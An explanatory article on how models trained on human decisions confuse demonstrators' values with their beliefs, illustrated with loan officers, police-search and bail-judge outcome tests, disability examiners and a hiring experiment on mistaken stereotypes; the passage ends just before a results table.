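# Separating demonstrators' values from their information when models imitate human judgments

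## What a human decision reveals: values, beliefs and regularities

Many machine-learning systems learn from human decisions, such as which loans bank staff approved, which diagnoses radiologists recorded, which applicants recruiters invited to interview, or which chatbot answers paid raters preferred. A person whose decisions or judgments a model learns from is called a *demonstrator*.

A decision depends on what the demonstrator wants and what they think is true. Someone who leaves the house without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, or may expect a dry day. Economists represent *values*, or what a person wants, as a utility function, which gives each possible result a number (machine-learning researchers call this a "reward function"). They represent *beliefs* as the probabilities the person assigns to those results. In the standard model, people choose the action with the highest expected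 utility, which is the sum of each result's utility times its believed probability. Values and beliefs are combined in that sum, so an observer who sees only the choice doesn't see either one separately.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, noted that economists usually infer how people decide from data on their choices, but that many different combinations of preferences and expectations may fit the same choices. Manski concluded that choice data alone are not enough to study decisions under partial information, and proposed asking people directly for their probabilities. The same problem arises when a model is trained on human choices. The model may also learn a regularity in the data that the demonstrator neither wanted nor believed in, because it helps predict the decisions.

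### Copying the choice or inferring the aim

*Imitation learning* trains a model to predict and reproduce the demonstrator's choice in each situation. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, classes it as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and actions. Imitation learning doesn't require assuming that the demonstrator chose well, but the copied decisions may not fit the demonstrator's underlying objectives. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) gives this weakness as a reason to look for the objectives instead.

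Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, instead starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for it. This requires an assumption about how reward produces behaviour, usually that the person maximises expected reward, with some random noise. Developers can then train a new system on the inferred reward, including in situations the demonstrator never faced. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter function for travellers' route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

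A *reward model* is a model that developers train on human comparisons to score outputs, and then use to train another model. Chatbot developers rely on it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict the picks:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

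Equal scores mean a 50% chance for either answer, and a lead of 2 means about 88% for the higher-scoring one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the last step, in which developers train the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the practice a close relative of IRL. The practice has the same ambiguity, because a rater who picks a false statement believing it is true still raises its score.

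### Three loan officers

Suppose a lender earns 300 when a borrower repays and loses 700 when a borrower defaults. Lending to someone with repayment probability p then brings in 300p − 700(1 − p) on average, which is zero at p = 70%. An officer who cares only about the lender's money should approve at 70% and above.

Applicants belong to group A or group B. Each file has a score s, which is the probability that a *group A* applicant with that file would repay. Three officers each approve A applicants with a score of 70% or more and B applicants with a score of 80% or more, but their reasons differ.

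| | How often B applicants repay | What the officer believes | Repayment chance the officer requires of B | Lowest B score approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | s | s | 80% | 80% |
| Officer 2 | s | s minus 10 points | 70% | 80% |
| Officer 3 | s minus 10 points | s minus 10 points | 70% | 80% |

Officer 1 knows that B applicants repay just as often as A applicants with the same file, but demands more of them anyway. Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*, which is unequal treatment that comes from the decider's preferences. The idea dates to Gary Becker's 1957 book on the economics of discrimination. In his encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker measured the strength of a prejudice by how much money or other resources a person will give up to avoid dealing with a group, and listed lending as an example. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking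 at Life*, Becker (1992) called such tastes "discrimination coefficients". Officer 1's coefficient is 100. If lending to a B applicant feels like an extra cost of 100, the officer approves only when 300p − 700(1 − p) − 100 is at least zero, which requires p to be at least 80%. Turning away a B applicant with a 79% chance of repaying costs the lender 90 in expected profit.

Officer 3 has no such taste. This officer knows that B applicants in the town repay 10 percentage points less often than A applicants at every score, so a B applicant with a score of 80% is as good a risk as an A applicant with 70%. Treating the groups unequally because of correct beliefs about their differences, when information about individuals is incomplete, is called *accurate statistical discrimination*. Becker's lecture credits the theory to Edmund Phelps, in 1972, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1973, though a version of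 Arrow's paper, *The Theory of Discrimination*, had circulated as a working paper in 1971. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) sets out Phelps's version for the labour market. Workers' productivity varies around a group average, and an employer who sees only a noisy signal of it, such as a test result, estimates it best by combining the signal with that average. Two workers with the same test result then get different wage offers if their groups' averages differ, even if the employer has no feelings about either group.

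"Accurate" describes the numbers and doesn't justify the practice. In Arrow's version, as Becker summarised it, employers' low expectations can lead members of a minority to invest less in education and skills, which makes the expectations true. Officer 3's ten-point gap could have arisen in a similar way.

Officer 2 applies the same 70% requirement to everybody and cares as much about the lender's money as officer 3, but has a false belief about B applicants. They repay at rate s, and the officer underestimates their chances by 10 points. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, argued that economists had largely overlooked this case. They reviewed the empirical discrimination literature from 1990 to 2018 and found that most papers tried to distinguish taste-based from statistical discrimination, while fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs.

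An analyst who knows that B applicants repay at rate s, and assumes that the officer knows it too, will conclude from officer 2's 80% cut-off that the officer requires an 80% chance of repayment from B applicants, which is true only of officer 1. Bohren and colleagues showed, in theory and in an experiment, that researchers who ignore mistaken beliefs will misclassify them as taste. Using an IRL method that assumes a well-informed demonstrator would lead to the same mistake with the same files, wrongly attributing to officer 2 a dislike of group B.

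There are more than three possibilities. If an officer takes d points off a B applicant's chance of repayment and requires a chance of at least t, the lowest score that gets a B applicant approved is t + d. We can infer from the decisions that this sum is 80, but not whether it is 80 + 0, 70 + 10, or 75 + 5. In the last case, the officer has a mild dislike and a mild misconception.

### What an imitator learns from them

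Suppose we train a separate imitator on each officer's past files, with the applicant's group, the score and the decision in every row. If the three officers see the same applicants, their datasets are identical, and the same training procedure produces the same model three times, one that approves A applicants from a score of 70% and B applicants from 80%. Each copy predicts its officer's next decision perfectly. More files would not help tell the officers apart, because they follow the same rule and will keep producing the same rows. Repayment records would help, since they could show whether B applicants with a score of 80% repay more often than A applicants with 70% (economists call this an outcome test), but a dataset of decisions does not contain them.

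The imitator may also learn a regularity that reflects no officer's values or beliefs. Suppose the lender deletes the group column before training, but the files still contain a postcode. Nine in ten applicants from the eastern district belong to B, and nine in ten from the western district belong to A. Among files that score between 70% and 80%, the officers approved every A applicant and refused every B applicant, so they approved about 10% of such files from the east and about 90% from the west. The model that best predicts these decisions will refuse the eastern files and approve the western ones. It will refuse an A applicant from the east who scores 75%, whom all three officers would have approved, and approve a B applicant from the west with the same score, whom all three would have refused. The model uses the postcode as a proxy for group because it correlates with the officers' decisions.

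Reward models have this problem too. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People will guess that the student likes small classes, not that the student prefers names earlier in the alphabet. The standard preference model treats all the differences it can represent between two options as equally plausible causes of the choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model write out reasons a person might give for choosing either option, reduced these to 10 or 15 named dimensions per domain, and steered the preference model towards them. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this improved predictions of choices the model had not been trained on.

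That is decent evidence that people's choices mostly depend on reasons they can name. But the gain comes from an assumption about what demonstrators care about, and that assumption did not come from the choices. If a loan officer based decisions on postcode, a list of respectable reasons for refusing a loan might hide it.

### When the difference matters

If the lender wants to reproduce the officers' decisions, and nothing about the applicants or the loans changes, a model that imitates the officers is enough, whatever their reasons were.

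This stops being true once the model has better information than the officer. Suppose it can read bank statements, which show that a particular B applicant with a score of 75% has a 75% chance of repaying. Officer 1 would still refuse, because this officer requires 80% from B applicants. Officer 2 would approve if persuaded by the statements. Officer 3 would also approve, having used the group average only because nothing better was available. The imitator refuses in all three cases because it learned to reproduce decisions that people made without the bank statements, and it cannot infer from those decisions what they would have decided with them.

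New conditions pull the officers apart as well. Suppose the lender starts taking collateral, and a default now costs 300 instead of 700. The break-even chance drops to 50%. Officers 2 and 3, still taking off their ten points, would approve B applicants from a score of 60%. Officer 1, who feels the same extra cost of 100 as before, needs 300p − 300(1 − p) − 100 to reach zero, and that takes a score of about 67%. The imitator stays at 70% and 80%, having never seen a loan with collateral. (If officer 1's dislike took the form of a flat ten-point surcharge, whatever the stakes, all three officers would agree on 60%. Even the shape of a taste is something one has to assume or measure.)

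Economists estimate preferences largely to make predictions like these. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has seldom changed it much, so past data contain little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car buyers want, then computed what they would do under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These findings depend on the assumptions behind the estimates, but a model that copied buyers' behaviour under the old tax would have had little basis for predicting the effects of a different one.

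In the third situation, the model is supposed to serve the person's aims. Officer 2 wants loans that borrowers repay but is bad at picking them, so a helpful assistant would set the cut-off for B applicants at 70% and explain why. To serve officer 1's aims, the same assistant would have to keep the cut-off at 80%, which would harm both the applicants and the lender. One may well think it should refuse, but that is an argument about whose values count. Officer 2's case doesn't raise that question, because the assistant is only correcting a mistake.

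### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) gives a general name to the gap between predicting what people do and learning what they want or know. An inversion problem arises when the goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not directly measure, so someone has to infer it from the behaviour. The paper criticises developers for repeatedly treating such problems as plain prediction.

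Their main illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. It reliably orders milk and finds new foods the owner turns out to like. The owner also has a weakness for Doritos, and used to limit how many they ate by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the owner eats every bag within reach, the pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them. Its predictions are right each time, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. This would be a success for a company trying to sell snacks, but the manufacturer in the story wanted a satisfied customer.

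Officer 2 acts on a false belief, but the pantry's owner knows what a large bag of Doritos does and eats it anyway. So behaviour can depart from a person's values without a factual error, through weak self-control, habit or tiredness. This happens to experts too. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, and in 2023 they knew of no algorithm for automating medical judgments that took fatigue into account. A model that predicts what a radiologist *says* about an X-ray will learn the late-shift mistakes along with the expertise.

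The pantry example is fictional, but Agan and colleagues audited a real system, Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The audit found that Feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the United States, or from Muslim friends of Hindu users in India, even after accounting for the user's interest in the content. In a survey, the same users appeared to value both groups of friends' posts equally. People may give flattering answers to such surveys, but two other findings do not depend on what users say about themselves. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task. Both findings fit the idea that Feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks that its users would not endorse on reflection.

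Kleinberg et al. argue that more data of the same kind will not fix this. They compare behavioural data to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return is uninformative without the physics of sound in water. Interpreting behaviour would similarly require a theory of how mental states produce it, and they acknowledge that formal methods for combining such theories with machine learning mostly do not exist yet. In the meantime, they suggest comparing quick behaviours, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end, and surveying a small sample of people to learn how their behaviour relates to what they want.

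The proposal's definition of "preferences" is a weakness. It takes them to be what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, so the owner's decision to buy small bags counts as the preference and the habit of finishing large ones does not. The proposal concedes that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences", whatever those may be. The loan officers are an easier case, because beliefs about repayment have a right answer. If asked how often B applicants with a score of 80% repay their loans, an honest officer 1 will say 80%, while officers 2 and 3 will both say 70%. Finding out who is mistaken requires checking the repayments.

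## Loans, police searches and bail: tests that look at outcomes

Suppose the lender now collects repayment records for the three officers' loans. The most informative borrowers are the *marginal* ones, whom an officer was barely willing to accept. All three officers require a score of at least 80% from group B applicants. Officers 1 and 2's B applicants repay as often as their scores predict, so their marginal B borrowers repay 80% of the time. Officer 3's B applicants repay ten percentage points less often than their scores predict, so the marginal ones repay 70% of the time. Marginal A borrowers repay 70% of the time under all three officers.

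This comparison is the *outcome test*, which Becker proposed. If a lender judges risks correctly and applies one standard to everyone, the last borrowers accepted from each group should be equally likely to repay. If marginal B borrowers repay more often, the lender has been turning away B applicants who were safer than some of the A applicants it accepted. The gap is ten points for officers 1 and 2 and zero for officer 3. So the test separates officer 3, who has correct beliefs and no dislike of group B, from the other two, but it can't distinguish officer 1's dislike from officer 2's mistake.

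A simpler alternative, called a benchmark test, compares approval rates. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that a gap in approval rates may reflect only differences in creditworthiness that the loan officer could see and the analyst can't. An outcome test doesn't require a list of everything the loan officer saw. It also works for police searches, with the direction reversed. If searches of one group turn up drugs or weapons less often, police are probably searching that group on weaker suspicion.

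### Why averages mislead

Records rarely show which cases were marginal, so analysts often compare the average outcomes of everyone accepted from each group, which can mislead. Suppose a lender accepts applicants from groups A and B only if they have at least a 70% chance of repaying. The accepted A applicants split evenly between people with a 75% chance and people with a 95% chance, so on average 85% repay. The accepted B applicants split evenly between 75% and 85%, so on average 80% repay. An analyst comparing these averages could wrongly conclude that the lender set a lower threshold for group B.

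If the lender raises the threshold for B to 80% and leaves A's at 70%, only the B applicants with an 85% chance of repaying get loans. This discrimination against B makes the average repayment rates of the two groups equal, at 85%.

Economists call this the *inframarginality* problem, because the averages include people who were well inside the margin. It arises whenever the spread of risks differs between groups. To address it, some researchers try to make the average equal the margin, some estimate the threshold with a statistical model, and others look for the marginal cases directly.

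### Police searches

Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, argued that the problem disappears if drivers respond to the police. In their model, a driver who carries drugs gains u if the police don't search the car and loses j if they do. With a search probability of γ, carrying drugs pays only if

(1 − γ)u > γj, or γ < u / (u + j)

Each search costs the police t, measured as a fraction of the value of a find, so searching a type of driver is worthwhile only if more than a share t of them carry drugs. If drivers with tinted windows carried drugs more often than that, the police would search all of them, and those drivers would stop carrying drugs. The two sides settle where every type of driver that the police search carries drugs at the rate t. The average success rate, or "hit rate", then equals the marginal one. If officers aren't prejudiced, t is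 the same for both races and so is the hit rate, even if police search one race far more often.

Their data covered about 1,600 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. African Americans were 63% of the people searched, while a study for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had put their share of motorists on that road at 18%. Knowles and colleagues found that searches turned up drugs on 34% of the African-American motorists searched and 32% of the white ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that the racial gap in searches was consistent with unprejudiced police trying to maximise arrests. Only 11% of searches of Hispanic motorists found drugs, which would indicate prejudice under the model, though there were just 97 such searches. The ACLU's lawyers had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar figures for Black and white drivers,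 arguing that equal hit rates showed that it was unnecessary to target Black motorists so heavily.

The model assumes that drivers know how likely the police are to search people like them, and that the police can search as many drivers of any type as they wish. Dharmapala's extension, also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, allows for offences of differing severity and for the police often not seeing potential offenders. Under this more general model, the same Maryland data are consistent both with no prejudice and with prejudice against African-American men, so the equal hit rates are weak evidence either way.

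Simoiu and colleagues dropped the assumption about drivers and tried to estimate the police's thresholds directly. In their *threshold test*, an officer who stops a car estimates the probability p that it contains contraband, searches if p is at least a threshold t, and finds contraband with probability p. For each race in each police department, the test has to infer the average of p, how widely p varies between drivers, and t, using only the search rate and the hit rate.

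A group's search rate and hit rate don't determine the threshold police apply to it, because both rates also depend on how risk is distributed within the group. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary towns. In both, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. In the first town, red drivers face the lower threshold (30% against 35%). In the second, blue drivers face the lower threshold (25% against 30%), but their risks vary more widely, so the rates are the same.

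To get round this, the test assumes that the average and spread of p for each racial group in each department combine an effect of race, which is the same in every department, and an effect of the department, which is the same for every race. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that leaves 606 unknowns to estimate from 800 observed rates. The researchers fitted the model to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

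| Drivers | Share searched | Share of searches finding contraband | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers are only three points apart, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, the two methods give opposite results. Searches there found contraband on 16% of Black drivers and 13% of white drivers, which would suggest discrimination against white drivers, but the threshold test estimated thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think this is because a larger share of the Black drivers stopped in Raleigh were obvious cases. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common per stop for Black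 drivers as for white drivers, and such searches succeed unusually often.

The gap in thresholds remained when they simulated officers whose thresholds varied from stop to stop. However, the result still depends on the assumed shape of the risks. Goel, who worked on the threshold test, later wrote with Gaebler that it is sensitive to the exact form of the model. The test also can't separate values from beliefs, because it assumes that contraband turns up as often as officers expect. An officer might require a 15% chance of finding contraband before searching any driver, but overestimate Black drivers' risk by eight percentage points. That officer would search Black drivers whose true risk was as low as 7%, and the mistake would appear in the model as a lower threshold.

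Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the two comparisons that are unreliable separately, which lets them draw conclusions from averages with weaker assumptions. In lending, their test indicates discrimination against group B only if both conditions hold: the lender approves B applicants less often, and those it approves repay more often.

Suppose the lender's standard for B is no higher than for A. If B applicants are better risks overall, the lender will approve at least as large a share of them as of A applicants. If they are worse risks overall, the ones it approves will repay no more often than approved A applicants. Either way, one of the two signs of discrimination is missing, so both can appear together only if the lender holds B to a higher standard.

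The argument works only if "better risks overall" means that the share of applicants who belong to B consistently rises, or consistently falls, as the likelihood of repayment increases. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It can fail when one group's risks are much easier to tell apart than the other's. In a counterexample from Gaebler and Goel, a lender applies the same 50% threshold to two groups, approves 50% of one and 38% of the other, and sees repayment rates of 62% and 67%. Their test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group.

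They found that the property held approximately in data on online lending, law students' bar exams, reoffending and police stops. In simulations with those data, the test was often inconclusive but almost never wrong when it gave an answer. These checks used estimated risks, since nobody can observe whether refused loan applicants would have repaid, but they're a reasonable sign that the assumption isn't far-fetched.

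The test was applied to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people. The combined test would be inconclusive for Raleigh, where police searched Black drivers more often and also found more. The test doesn't measure the size of a double standard, and officers who misjudge a group's risk can fail it in the same way as officers who dislike the group.

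### Lenient and strict bail judges

The most direct fix is to find the marginal cases. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) did this for American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant can go home before trial. Judges usually decide within a day or two of the arrest, after a hearing of a few minutes. They are supposed to release most defendants while limiting the risk that someone commits another crime or fails to appear in court.

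Philadelphia and Miami-Dade rotate judges through shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random, and lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 white defendants, and police rearrest nine of them before their cases end. A lenient judge releases 70, and police rearrest 11. The ten extra releases led to two extra rearrests, so the rearrest rate among the defendants on whom the judges disagree is about 20%. The analyst can calculate this rate without knowing who those defendants are. The same calculation for Black defendants gives a second rate to compare with the first.

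Arnold and colleagues applied a statistical version of this method, which uses each judge's leniency in other cases, to about 256,000 cases. They estimated that 23.6% of marginal white defendants were rearrested, compared with 1.4% of marginal Black defendants. This gap of 22.2 percentage points implies that judges detained Black defendants who were much safer than some of the white defendants they released. A different method that gave every judge equal weight produced a gap of 23.1 points. The direction of the gap is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain, since the first estimate has a margin of error of around 20 points either way.

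Among all released defendants, however, Black defendants were 1.9 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than white defendants. On its own, this difference in averages would suggest the opposite, that judges were too lenient towards Black defendants.

The design assumes that a judge affects rearrest only through the decision to release or detain. It also assumes that judges agree on the order in which to release people of the same race, so that a lenient judge would release everybody a strict judge would. If judges differ in how well they spot dangerous defendants, a strict judge may release some people whom a lenient judge would hold, and comparing the two judges no longer isolates the marginal cases.

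Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime too. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same offence, rearrest figures overstate how often marginal Black defendants reoffend, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studies judges in New York City and allows for differences in their skill, which requires stronger assumptions about how their information varies. It finds both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

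### What a gap at the margin can rule out

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang set out two models of a biased judge. In one, the judge knows the risks but sees less benefit in releasing Black defendants. In the other, the judge values release equally but overestimates Black defendants' risk. The two judges can make identical decisions, as officers 1 and 2 can, so both models predict the same gap at the margin. The paper offers suggestive evidence for mistaken stereotypes, including a smaller gap among experienced judges, but that evidence does not come from the outcome test.

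*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) shows what the test can establish without a detailed model of the judge. Suppose a judge makes accurate predictions from some set of information, which may include race, and releases everybody with a predicted risk of up to 20%. People with a predicted risk of 20% will then reoffend 20% of the time, whatever their race. A racial gap in reoffending at that threshold is therefore incompatible with accurate statistical discrimination, and the analyst can conclude this without knowing what information the judge used. The gap could come from taste, mistaken beliefs, or an aim other than the one the law gives the judge.

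Hull also proposed looking at how outcomes change as a judge releases more people. A judge who ranks defendants accurately releases the safest first, so each additional group should be riskier than the one before. This is true even if the judge sets a stricter threshold for Black defendants. If each additional group is no riskier than the one before, taste alone can't explain the judge's decisions. The judge must be ranking people badly, or ranking them by something other than risk of misconduct.

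Texas highway troopers seem to search minority drivers more, and the outcome test alone would miss this because the troopers' marginal hit rates don't differ by race. Feigenberg and Miller (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, found no relationship between how often a trooper searches cars and how often those searches find contraband. If troopers started with the most suspicious drivers, the ones who search more should succeed less often. Hull interprets this to mean that, among drivers who look similar in the records, the typical trooper searches more or less at random, but searches minority drivers more.

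The slope of outcomes can reveal errors that scramble the ranking of applicants, but not a uniform error against one group. Officer 2 takes ten points off every B applicant, which leaves their order unchanged. If this officer became more generous, the next B borrowers would repay slightly less often than the last ones, just as they would under officer 1. Hull would describe both officers as behaving *as if* they had a taste for discrimination, but says explicitly that such labels describe what the behaviour is consistent with, not what the person really thinks.

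Passing the test doesn't make a decision fair or legal either. Officer 3 passes while turning away B applicants because of their group. American police generally may not use a driver's race to decide whom to search, even if doing so would improve their predictions. For this reason, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull also measured how differently judges treat Black and white defendants who have the same potential for misconduct, whatever the cause. This unequal treatment accounted for two-thirds of the gap in release rates in New York.

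### Whether other aims count as bias

Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy objected that a gap at the margin may have nothing to do with the decision-maker's attitude toward race. Hull, who disagrees with them, describes their model. A judge weighs a defendant's risk against the benefit of release, which may depend on race and other characteristics. They call the judge biased against Black defendants only if the judge sees less benefit in releasing a Black defendant than an otherwise identical white defendant.

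A loan officer could fail the outcome test without being biased in this sense. Suppose an officer dislikes lending to self-employed people and requires an 80% chance of repayment from them, but 70% from employees, regardless of group. If half of the marginal borrowers in group A and 90% of those in group B are self-employed, 75% of group A's marginal borrowers will repay, compared with 79% of group B's. The rates differ by four points, although no B applicant would have done better as an A applicant with the same job and chance of repaying. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy concluded that the test is generally uninformative about bias unless the threshold depends on race alone, which they considered a very restrictive assumption.

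Part of Hull's reply is to define bias more broadly. A loan officer is supposed to judge repayment, so a dislike of self-employment that falls mostly on group B counts as bias under this definition. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang also count such cases as bias. When they reweighted the Black defendants to resemble the white ones in recorded characteristics, such as the type of crime, their estimates barely changed. A similar dislike is therefore less likely to explain the bail results, unless the judges cared about something that wasn't recorded.

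The narrower definition also requires the analyst to decide which information the judge is responsible for using. A judge might overlook some clues in an interview but predict accurately from the rest, and apply one threshold to everyone. If the analyst measures against the full interview, this judge's standard seems to vary from defendant to defendant, so Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy would call the outcome test uninformative. Hull would say the judge passes the test, because the judge is only inattentive.

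Both sides accept that the gap can come from something other than a dislike of the group, and the right definition depends on its use. Hull's definition suits a court system that wants to know whether judges are sticking to their task. But to infer what the loan officer values, we would need to know that the officer dislikes self-employment. A model that attributed the gap to a dislike of group B would wrongly predict how the officer treats a B applicant with a salary.

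### Specifying the aim and the information

In *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, Low and Pistaferri (2025) argue that to test for taste-based discrimination, an analyst must specify the decider's goal, what the decider knows, the true condition of the person being judged, and which later outcome to use as evidence of that condition. They study the US Social Security Administration, which awards disability benefits to people whose health prevents them from working. Its examiners reject 65% of women's applications and 54% of men's.

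One outcome test would check whether rejected disability applicants go back to work. If examiners set a higher bar for women, more of the rejected women should be disabled, and fewer should find jobs. But fewer would also find jobs if employers discriminated against women, and anyone relying on the test would then wrongly blame the examiners. The right outcome to measure also depends on the decision-maker's aim. A bail judge may be trying to prevent new crimes, missed court dates or interference with witnesses, and a defendant who poses little risk of one may still pose a risk of another.

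Low and Pistaferri also claim that average outcomes can mislead even when men and women have the same distribution of risks. In their numerical example, half the applicants of each sex are disabled, and only those who aren't disabled work after a rejection. Examiners hold women to a higher standard and reject 67% of them, compared with 53% of men. But in both groups 57% of the rejected applicants work, so the test doesn't detect the double standard.

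This example seems to depend on examiners being wrong about the applicants, although the paper's model assumes that they are right. With the numbers given, their estimates of the chance of disability average about 41%, but the true rate is 50%. If the estimates were accurate and had the same distribution for both sexes, setting a higher threshold for women would always add people to the rejected pool who were more likely to be disabled than those already in it. A smaller share of the rejected women would then work, as Becker's test requires. The example therefore shows that mistaken beliefs can hide a double standard.

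Their own method uses answers to a long-running survey instead of employment. In the survey, people over 50 report whether their health prevents them from working. Linking these answers to the examiners' decisions gives a measure of disability for rejected applicants as well as successful ones, whereas lenders and bail judges see outcomes only for the people they accept. They then predicted each applicant's chance of being disabled from the kind of information on the application form. Examiners at this stage decide on paper, without meeting the applicant, so the analysts could come unusually close to having the same information as the examiners.

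Women were 12 percentage points more likely to be rejected than men with the same predicted chance of disability. The thresholds that would produce the observed rejection rates also differed by 12 points. Low and Pistaferri call this strong evidence of taste-based discrimination against women.

It is good evidence that examiners held women to a higher standard, if the survey answers are reliable and the examiners saw nothing important that the analysts didn't. Attributing that standard to taste also requires assuming that the examiners' beliefs were accurate. If they underestimated how often women with a given medical history are unable to work, as officer 2 underestimates B applicants, they would reject too many women even without preferring men. Low and Pistaferri acknowledge that taste would then be hard to separate from mistaken beliefs, and their data don't record what the examiners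 believed.

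## Hiring experiments: telling dislike from mistaken belief

Few studies of discrimination record what the deciders believed. Of the 105 papers in the review by Bohren and colleagues, 65 discussed whether the cause was taste or statistical discrimination, and 49 ran a formal test to separate the two. Only 11 mentioned that the deciders' beliefs might be wrong, and 7 tested whether they were. Bohren and colleagues think mistaken beliefs were a reasonable alternative explanation in nearly all of the others.

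In their own paper, first circulated in 2019 and published in a journal in 2025, Bohren and colleagues work out how much this omission matters and propose three remedies.

### One cut-off, many employers

Suppose an employer sees a job applicant's test score s, which is the applicant's productivity plus some random noise. The employer also has beliefs about the applicant's group: its average productivity μ, how tightly its members cluster around that average (τ), and how precisely the test measures them (η). The employer's best estimate of the applicant's productivity is a weighted average of the group average and the score:

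(τμ + ηs) / (τ + η)

The employer hires anyone whose estimate reaches u, the productivity required of that group. Solving for s gives the lowest score that gets an applicant hired:

cut-off = u + (τ/η)(u − μ)

Here u represents the employer's values, and the other three numbers are beliefs, which may be wrong. A higher requirement or a lower opinion of the group raises the cut-off.

In an example from the paper, τ/η is 0.25. The employer requires a productivity of 6 from group M and believes that M averages 5, so the cut-off for M is 6.25. The cut-off for group F is 6.75. Any of these employers would set it there:

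| Productivity required of F | Believed average of F | Cut-off for F |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 5 | 6.75 |
| 6.3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 6.0 | 3 | 6.75 |
| 5.8 | 2 | 6.75 |

The first employer thinks the groups are equally productive but demands more of F. The third applies the same requirement to everyone but thinks F is less productive. The fourth favours F, but thinks the group is so much less productive that its members still need a higher score. Bohren and colleagues call the full set of such combinations an *isodiscrimination curve*, by analogy with economists' indifference curves, which show the bundles of goods a consumer likes equally.

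The curve is a straight line for the loan officers because their required repayment chance and deduction for group B always add up to 80. Officer 1 requires 80 and deducts 0, while officer 2 requires 70 and deducts 10. Officer 3 is at the same point as officer 2 because the curve plots what people believe, whether or not they are right.

Employers can also treat groups differently while believing that their averages are equal. If the employer in the example required 6 from both groups and thought both averaged 5, but considered the test only a third as precise for F, the cut-off for F would again be 6.75, because a high score from F would be less convincing. But if the employer would hire a typical member of the group without any test and only wants to avoid the worst candidates, doubts about the test help F, because a low score is less convincing too.

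Data on actual productivity are not enough to tell dislike from mistaken belief. An analyst who assumes that beliefs are accurate can mistake an error for taste, as with officer 2, but can also miss some of the taste when the employer overestimates the group. Suppose F really averages 4.5, so that the analyst infers a requirement of 6.3. If the employer believes that F averages 5, the true requirement is 6.4, and the analyst has underestimated the dislike.

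### The experiment

To see whether this happens in practice, Bohren and colleagues recruited 589 online workers from the United States and India, who each answered 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people from the same two countries acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 workers' profiles, which listed age, gender and nationality among details such as favourite film and coffee or tea preference, but not the worker's score. The employers knew the average score was about 37.

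For each profile, the employer named the highest wage they would pay. The researchers then picked one worker and drew a random price. If the employer's offer was above that price, the employer paid the worker that price and received one cent per correct answer. The offer determined only whether the hire went ahead, not the price, so employers had no reason to offer more or less than they thought the worker was worth.

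Afterwards the employers estimated each group's average score. The table compares the gaps in their offers with the gaps in actual scores and in their estimates.

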